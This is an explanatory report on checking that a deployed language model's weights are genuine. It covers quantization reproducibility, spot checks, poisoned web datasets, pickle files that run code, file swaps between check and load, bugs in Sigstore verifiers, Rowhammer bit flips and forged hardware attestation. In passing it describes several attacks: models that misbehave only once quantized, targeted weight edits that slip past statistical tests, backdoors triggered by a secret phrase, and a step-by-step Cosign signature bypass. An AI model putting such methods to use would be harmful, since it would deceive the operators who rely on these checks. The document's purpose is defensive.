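Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they have to round the results of most calculations. NVIDIA, in a guide to floating-point arithmetic, gives the example of computing x² − 1 for x = 1.0008 with five significant digits. The exact value of x² is 1.00160064. A computer can round after the multiplication or wait until the end:

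```
Round twice:  1.00160064 becomes 1.0016;  1.0016 − 1 = 0.0016000
Round once:   1.00160064 − 1 = 0.00160064, which becomes 0.0016006
```

Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. Contraction is when the compiler uses this instruction in place of a separate multiplication and addition. The fused result is usually more accurate, but both results are correct under the standard for computer arithmetic.

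The difference matters because the quantizer chooses each block's scale by trying several candidates and keeping the one that causes the smallest error. Suppose one candidate's error is 0.0016003, and the calculation above gives the error of a second. A computer that rounds twice keeps the second candidate, while one that rounds once keeps the first. The two computers then store different scales for the block and may also store different codes for its weights.

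According to Meijer (2025), in *[Clang][doc] -ffp-contract options and standard compliance*, the Clang compiler by default fuses operations within a single statement of a program, while GCC, another widely used compiler, also fuses them across statements. Intel (2026) lists the same default as GCC's for its own compiler. Whether operations are fused also depends on the processor. The recent x86 builds that Liu and Tsai tested used only the basic x86 instructions for quantizing, which don't include a fused multiply-add. ARM processors have one, and Clang used it.

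Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four types on both kinds of processor. Each computer produced the same bytes on every run, but with default settings their outputs matched for only one type. Compiling the program with `-ffp-contract=off`, which forbids fusing, made all four types match. A contributor to llama.cpp had already found the cause and proposed this option in July 2026, and Liu and Tsai independently confirmed the result.

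The setting seems to reduce quality very little. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 percent. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, so the true effect could easily be zero. They tested only one small model, one type of quantization and one collection of text, which is weak evidence about models in general, but an effect this small is no cause for concern.

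As of September 2026, the developers of llama.cpp hadn't adopted the proposal. Even if they do, publishers will still need to record the program's version and build settings, because the proposed option can't compensate for other changes between versions. It also wouldn't have fixed the blocks of zeros.

### Comparing the copies statistically

If the company can't reproduce the volunteer's file exactly, it might convert the original and measure how much its copy differs from the volunteer's. Rounding differences tend to be small. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and Tsai quantized to four bits, changing the contraction setting altered 0.22 percent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Moving a randomly chosen weight to the next available code typically changed that weight about 20 times as much.

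They used this gap to design a test. It counts the weights that differ by more than a certain amount and raises an alarm if the count is higher than in any honest pair they had measured. The test caught every copy in which they had randomly changed at least 0.2 percent of the weights. Below that level, honest differences could hide the edits, so an attacker could have changed about two million of this model's weights without raising the alarm. The same share of the laboratory's 70 billion weights would be 140 million, although nobody has measured the limit for a model that large. An attacker can also hide more edits when the company has to consider more environments plausible.

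Random edits are an easy test, because an attacker would choose the edits that do the most harm. Liu and Tsai made a targeted edit that changed the model's next word on two test prompts, and none of their statistics detected it. Exact re-derivation would have. Statistical comparison can therefore reveal a badly made copy or crude tampering, but passing it is little evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't altered the copy.

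### The arithmetic of a spot check

The company can also save work by re-deriving only part of the copy exactly. It divides the quantized file into N blocks, picks k at random, rebuilds those blocks from the original, and compares the bytes. Suppose an attacker has altered m blocks without knowing which ones the company will pick.

The company can choose its k blocks in C(N, k) ways, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N. If a choice misses every altered block, all k blocks must come from the N − m unaltered ones, and there are C(N − m, k) such choices. Each choice is equally likely, so the probability of finding at least one altered block is

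P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

If two of ten blocks have been altered, a company that checks three at random has 120 possible choices. Of these, 56 miss both altered blocks, so the chance of detection is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

A real file has far more blocks. The type of quantization that Liu and Tsai studied groups weights into sets of 256, so a 70-billion-parameter model has about 273 million sets. For such large numbers, P is very close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^m, because each altered set has a chance of 1 − k/N of escaping the sample. If the attacker altered 100 sets and the company wants a 95 percent chance of noticing, it needs

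(1 − k/N)^100 = 0.05

which gives k/N = 0.0295. The company has to rebuild about 8.1 million sets.

| Altered sets | Sets to check for a 95 percent chance | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82,000 | 0.03 percent |
| 100 | 8.1 million | 3 percent |
| 1 | 260 million | 95 percent |

A spot check is therefore likely to miss a few well-chosen changes, just as a statistical test is.

Sampling saves less than the table suggests. To rebuild one set, the company needs the corresponding 256 original weights and has to know they are genuine. The laboratory's manifest gives one digest for each complete weight file, so the company must download a whole file to check any part of it. A random sample of 82,000 sets would almost certainly include sets from all 24 weight files, so the company would have to download nearly the whole release. A Merkle tree over small pieces of the original would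 avoid this. Without one, the company may as well repeat the entire conversion.

### An honest conversion of a malicious original

Re-derivation shows that a copy came from a particular original by particular steps. It can't show that the original was harmless, just as a dataset's digest can't reveal poisoning from before it was hashed. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. If the laboratory released such a model and the volunteer converted it honestly, the company's rebuild would still match the volunteer's copy bit for bit.

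The evaluator's report might not help, because the evaluator tested the full-precision model. Even without an attacker, tests of the original are only indirect evidence about a copy with different weights. The better solution is for the evaluator to test the quantized file as well and publish its digest. The company can then check that it has the tested copy by comparing its own file's digest with the published one, without reproducing anything.

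The laboratory can make converted copies easier to check by converting the model itself. IBM uses an automated process in its *gguf* repository to convert and test its Granite models, then publish them in several quantized versions. If a laboratory includes its own quantized files in a signed manifest, users who trust its release don't also have to trust a volunteer's conversion.

If no such file exists, the company could check the original files against the laboratory's 30 digests, quantize the model on its own computers, and record a digest of the result for later checks. It would have to download 140 GB and trust its copy of the quantizing program, but it wouldn't need to work out a stranger's settings. It could also keep the original weights, the recipe and the calibration file so that an auditor could repeat the conversion.

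### Web images that changed innocently

Datasets of web links have a similar problem, because websites change their files for ordinary reasons. To stop attackers from replacing images through expired domains, Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dataset publishers include a SHA-256 digest of every image, so the download program could discard any that didn't match.

Two older face datasets already included digests, but most of the programs people used to download them never checked those digests. Dataset publishers added SHA-256 digests to six datasets after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

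They then measured how much data the check would throw away. They had the original files of a dataset called Conceptual Captions, which someone had downloaded in 2018, and they downloaded the same links again in 2023:

| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online with a matching digest | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

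A user who enforced the digests would have kept a third of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues searched this dataset for signs of a real attack and found none. One domain had changed hands, but the new owner was only showing advertisements.

The researchers found a similar pattern in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images. Five months after its release, roughly 175 million had changed. They had to judge this by visual similarity because they didn't have the original files. They looked at a few thousand of the affected domains and saw nothing malicious.

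An attack would be hard to notice among so many harmless changes. Earlier experiments showed that controlling 0.01 percent of a dataset can be enough to poison a model trained on it. For Conceptual Captions, that is 330 images, which an attacker could hide among the 1.8 million that had changed anyway. A user who accepts mismatches because most are harmless would also accept those 330.

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so checking images with one would keep more of the data. But perceptual hashes aren't collision resistant. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, which makes perceptual hashing a poor defence against the attack they describe.

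*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a more recent figure on the loss of linked data, for *DataComp*, a large collection of image links. In a crawl that ended in April 2026, 76 percent of the links tried still returned a file. The crawl didn't compare digests, so some of those files may have changed.

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) compared archived documents from German university websites with the versions still online. They had built a dataset from copies that an archive collected between 2012 and 2025. In August 2026 they tried to download a sample of the documents again from the original addresses. They could still get 40 percent of the PDF files, and 56 percent of those were identical to the archived copies. Of the PDFs collected in June 2025, 83 percent were still available, compared with 18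 percent of those from February 2013. Discarding documents that have changed or vanished would therefore leave a dataset with too many recent ones.

Even identical PDFs often failed a later check, because the dataset identifies each document by a digest of its extracted text, and only 36 percent of the identical PDFs produced the same text again. As with the quantized models, the processing wasn't repeatable. The program that reads text from the page images doesn't always give the same output for the same input. A digest of the original PDF would have confirmed that the source hadn't changed.

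The most reliable remedy is to keep the original files. A digest doesn't depend on a file's source, so a user could get a missing image or PDF from any archive and check it against the published digest. The obstacle to sharing originals is often legal. Idahl and colleagues have the full text of their dataset but publish only the links and descriptions, because European copyright law leaves it unclear whether they may distribute the text. They may give named researchers temporary access to it for non-commercial replication studies.

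## Running the check and loading the model

Suppose the company has the laboratory's 30 files, a signed manifest and a digest it trusts. It can still end up running an altered model if its software opens a file before checking it, loads a different copy from the one it hashed, or carries on after an error. The safe order is:

1. Before downloading anything, write down the version the company wants, the account that should have signed it and, if the evaluator published it, the manifest's digest.
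2. Download the files to a folder where only the checking program can write.
3. Check the signature on the manifest and confirm that it came from the expected account.
4. Hash all 30 files and compare their names and digests with the manifest.
5. Load the same bytes that passed the check.
6. Stop if any step fails or doesn't finish.

The program checks the signature before the hashes because it takes the expected digests from the manifest, which an attacker may have written. The last step is easy to get wrong. If the program skips the signature check when it finds no signature, an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the signature. In a Linux script, `verify; load` loads the model even if verification fails, while `verify && load` loads it only if verification succeeds.

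### Files that run code when opened

Developers have long saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One kind of instruction calls a function, and the file supplies both the function's name and its inputs. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs an operating-system command when someone opens it with an ordinary pickle loader. Hashing the file after loading it is too late, because the command may already have copied passwords or replaced the verifier with one that always reports "valid".

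A safetensors file contains only numbers and a short description of them, so opening one doesn't run code unless the loader has a bug. Since early 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked most function calls when it opens a pickle file. That April, its developers disclosed a flaw in older versions that let malicious files get around the same restriction. The company should therefore check a pickle file's hash before opening it, even with the restriction on, although this doesn't help if the original file was malicious.

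### A file swapped after the check

A verifier usually opens a file by name and hashes it, and the loader later opens the file by name again. An attacker who can write to the folder can swap in a doctored file between these two steps, and the company will load it even though the original passed the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. With a large model, the attacker has plenty of time, because file 1 may sit unguarded for minutes while the verifier hashes the other 29.

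Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn about this gap and propose closing it by hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. But their sample code for PyTorch has the same gap. It reads a file, hashes it on the GPU, and then passes the file's name to PyTorch, which reads it from disk a second time. If the caller supplies no signing keys, the code also accepts any file, because it marks the file as verified without comparing its digest with anything. The listing shows only the main functions, so a full version may do more.

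The simplest remedy is to read each file into memory once, hash it there, and load the model from that memory. The company can do this one file at a time, so it needs about 6 GB of spare memory instead of 140 GB. It should make sure the loader doesn't map the file. Mapping leaves the data on disk and fetches parts of it as the program needs them, so if someone overwrites the file after the check, the model may read the new weights.

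Linux offers another remedy, called fs-verity, for files that have to stay on disk. It makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree over its contents. Whenever Linux reads a block of the file from disk, it checks the block against the tree and returns an error if the block has changed. The company should turn fs-verity on first and then compare the file with the laboratory's digest, because the tree protects whatever the file contained when the tree was built. Someone could still replace the whole file, so the loader also has to compare the file's fs-verity digest with the one the company recorded.

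### What Modelstamp catches

Modelstamp, which Dhekne published in September 2026, follows most of this order. It authenticates its record of the model, checks the file's size and SHA-256 digest, compares software versions, and only then opens the model. But it reads the file twice, once to hash it and once to load it, so someone could swap the file between the two reads.

Dhekne's eight tests of the record and the model file came out as the design predicted:

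| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Model file altered, record unchanged | Rejected |
| Digest in the record altered, model unchanged | Rejected |
| Signed model and record replaced with an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| Both replaced and signed with an unknown key | Rejected |
| Model and unsigned record replaced together | Accepted |
| Model's description altered in an unsigned record | Accepted |
| Both replaced by someone who has the shared key | Accepted |
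| Older valid pair put back | Accepted |

"Signed" here means protected by an HMAC. Modelstamp rejected the unsigned pair only because the user had told it to require an HMAC. The second accepted change is less serious than the others because it left the model intact, but it could mislead someone who relies on the description.

Another 14 tests covered changes to the software around a model. Dhekne saved a model in one Python environment and checked it in another. Modelstamp flagged all ten changes to packages the model depended on, including a small update of the machine-learning library scikit-learn from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. It correctly raised no warning in the other four tests, in which either nothing had changed or only unrelated packages had, in one case six at once.

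Dhekne wrote both the library and the tests, so the results show that Modelstamp works as designed, but not how often it would catch a real problem. Modelstamp would also be of limited use to the company. It tracks nine packages, mostly for models that work with tables of data, and PyTorch isn't among them, so it wouldn't detect a PyTorch upgrade. When it does find a changed package, by default it prints a warning and loads the model anyway.

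### How long 140 GB takes

Modelstamp took a median of 3.334 seconds over three runs to check a 1 GiB file, or about 307 MiB a second. At that rate, checking the laboratory's release would take 435 seconds, or just over seven minutes. Dhekne ran each check once before timing it so that the file was already in memory, and a slow disk would add to the total.

Other processors are faster. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, or 50 to 100 seconds for the release. The company can also hash several files at once. With one processor core for each of the 24 weight files, it could finish in about 18 seconds even at Modelstamp's speed on each core, if the disk could deliver 7.7 GB a second.

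Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the hashing to the GPU. Their system, Sentry, loads a model into GPU memory and divides it into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Thousands of small processing units hash the blocks in parallel, and the system combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version reads the weights in place. Another version first copies them into one continuous stretch of memory, which doubles the memory needed.

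| Hash function | Processor | Speed compared with a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | RTX A6000 | 1.1 to 30 times |
| SHA-256 | A100 | Up to 52 times |
| SHA-3 | RTX A6000 | Up to 269 times |

The gain is smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The comparison also favours the GPU, because the CPU version could use only one of the 64 cores in Gan and Ghodsi's test computer on a file, since ordinary SHA-256 processes one block after another. The largest model they tested was 8.6 GB, and a 140 GB model would need several GPUs. Copying that model from the disk to the GPUs would take at least 4.4 seconds at the 32 GB a second that Spoczynski and Melara give for the connection, however fast the hashing is.

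Sentry can also use lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together instead of combining them in a tree. The GPU can add them in any order, and each digest includes the block's position, so rearranging the blocks changes the sum. But Gan and Ghodsi use 64-byte sums, while the scheme's designers use 2,048 bytes. An attacker can make small changes to many blocks until the sum matches the original model's. With a method Wagner published in 2002, matching a given 140 GB model's 64-byte sum would take roughly 2^45 hashes, or about nine hours at 2^30 hashes a second, so the company should use the tree.

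Hashing in GPU memory closes the gap between checking and loading, because the GPU checks the copy it is about to use. However, pickle files should be checked before they are opened, and PyTorch has to open the file before the weights can reach the GPU. Sentry therefore suits formats such as safetensors. It checks only the weights, not the chat template or other small files. The laboratory would also have to publish a second digest, because the tree's root differs from the file's SHA-256 digest.

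Spoczynski and Melara's system uses SHA-256 or SHA-384 on Intel GPUs. They write that the time to check a 100 GB model drops from minutes to seconds, which is too vague to compare with Sentry's results. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, their method loads one piece, hashes it, deletes it and moves on to the next. The GPU then has to load the model again to run it, so the model could be changed after the check.

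Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signer's computer, the user's computer and Sigstore's keys are secure, but not the hosting site, the network or the stored files. Spoczynski and Melara aim to avoid trusting the user's operating system as well. They rely on Intel processors that isolate a program from the rest of the computer, and on a planned extension of this protection to GPUs. Until GPUs have this protection, their system offers faster hashing but doesn't protect against someone who controls the machine.

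### Verifiers that reported success by mistake

A verifier is a program, and it may have bugs. In March 2026, developers disclosed one in sigstore-ruby, which checks Sigstore signatures for programs written in Ruby. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MHG6-2Q2V-9H2C* (2026), the main function called a second function to compare the file's digest with the signed one:

```
verify_in_toto(input, in_toto)
```

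The second function correctly returned a failure if the digests differed, but the main function ignored it and still reported success. An attacker could have attached a genuine signed statement for one file to any other file. Version 0.2.3 fixed this by passing the failure on, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-31830* (2026).

Cosign, Sigstore's main command-line tool, had a different bug. A user can tell it which account should have signed a file. Docker Scout's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* explains how an attacker could get around this with an older type of signature file:

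1. The attacker signs a malicious file with their own key.
2. In the field for the Sigstore certificate, they put only their public key.
3. Cosign fails to read the field as a certificate, so it tries to read it as a key and succeeds.
4. Because it now has a key, it skips the checks on the certificate, including the account name.
5. It finds that the signature matches the attacker's key and prints "Verified OK".

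The attacker's key even replaced a trusted key that the user had supplied. Versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5 fix the bug, and the newer type of signature file was never affected. The program should have stopped when a reading failed, but it tried something less strict instead.

A third bug, listed in NVD's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026), meant that Cosign could accept a public log entry that had nothing to do with the file. Someone who had stolen a signing key could have used it without leaving a record for the owner to find. Cosign's developers had fixed this problem before, but Docker Scout reports that they brought it back when they reorganized the code.

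These bugs were in the Ruby client and Cosign, not in the Python library that signs models, but they show why the company should test its verifier with files that ought to fail. These could include a model with one changed byte, a valid signature from a different model, and a signature from the wrong account. The company should repeat the tests after each update. The changed-byte test would have exposed the Ruby bug, but none of the three would have exposed the account bug in Cosign, which needed a deliberately malformed certificate. A separate program that compares the files with the evaluator's digests would have caught a doctored model in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the signature.

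### Comparing digests by eye

People also make mistakes when comparing digests. In a 2018 study, *Towards Usable Checksums*, Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues asked 40 students in Lausanne to download four programs, compute their SHA-256 digests and compare each with the one on the download page. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. For the third program, the researchers had changed the middle 44 of the 64 digits on the page, leaving the first ten and last ten unchanged.

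Fifteen of the 40 students didn't notice. Those who did looked at the digests for an average of 15.6 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for the others. The number of glances fell steadily along the digest, from about 25 at the first quarter to 11 at the last. The 12 students who already knew what digests were for did no better than the rest, although the group was too small to rule out a real difference.

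The students knew they were in an experiment and had been told to compare the digests, so people at home may do worse. But few attackers could create a file that matches 20 chosen digits, because that would take about 2^80 hashes, or 36 million years at 2^30 hashes a second. An attacker who could match only the first few digits would leave more differences for people to notice.

Cherubini and colleagues then gave the students a browser extension that compared the digests automatically and showed a warning if they differed. Only 40 percent of the students stopped when they saw the warning. The most common reason the others gave for continuing was that they tended to ignore pop-up messages. The researchers concluded that the extension should block a mismatched file by default instead of asking the user what to do.

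The company would have to compare 30 digests. At 15.6 seconds each, a careful employee would need about eight minutes, longer than Modelstamp would take to hash the whole release. A program can compare them instantly, without the risk of errors from fatigue.

### Changes in memory

After the company loads the model, the weights in memory can change while the files on disk stay intact. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that this works on an NVIDIA GPU. They cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80 percent to less than 1 percent by flipping a single bit.

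One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store numbers. In float16, the number 0.5 is

0 01110 0000000000

The five bits in the middle set the number's scale. Changing the first of them from 0 to 1 turns 0.5 into 32,768, and a weight that large can overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, so the risk is mainly to companies that share one with strangers. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so it can repair a single flipped bit. The company could also rehash the weights in GPU memory periodically, as an example in Spoczynski and Melara's paper does every 30 seconds. Rehashing would reveal a change that was still there at the next check, but the model could give wrong answers until then.

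### A model on someone else's computer

Many companies send text to a provider that runs the model for them, so they have no files to hash. The provider could send a company the correct digest for the laboratory's model while running a cheaper quantized copy. The company could send the same questions to the provider and to its own copy of the model, then compare the answers statistically. This might reveal a poor substitute, but it would probably miss a model that behaves differently only after a secret phrase.

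Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. A check could work like this:

1. The provider publishes the program that will run the model. The program contains the model's digest and loads only files that match it.
2. The processor hashes the program as it starts.
3. The company sends the provider a random number.
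4. The processor signs a report containing the program's digest, the random number and a public key that the program has just created.
5. The company checks the signature with the processor manufacturer's certificate and compares the program's digest with the published one.
6. The company encrypts its questions so that only the program with the matching private key can read them.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. The public key stops the provider from showing a report from one computer and sending the questions to another. If the GPU does the calculations, it has to produce a report too, or the provider could alter the weights after they leave the CPU.

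The company now has to trust the manufacturer and the signing key inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that undermined this trust. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sat between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could look for repeated patterns. From these they recovered an Intel signing key, which they used to sign false reports that appeared to come from a secure, fully updated machine. They also showed that someone could use such reports to pass off an unprotected NVIDIA GPU as a protected one.

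Intel and AMD don't intend their protection to stop attacks that require physical access to the server. Such access is hard for an outside hacker to get, but the provider has it because it owns the server. Attestation therefore protects the company well from intruders and from the provider's remote staff, but less well from a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.
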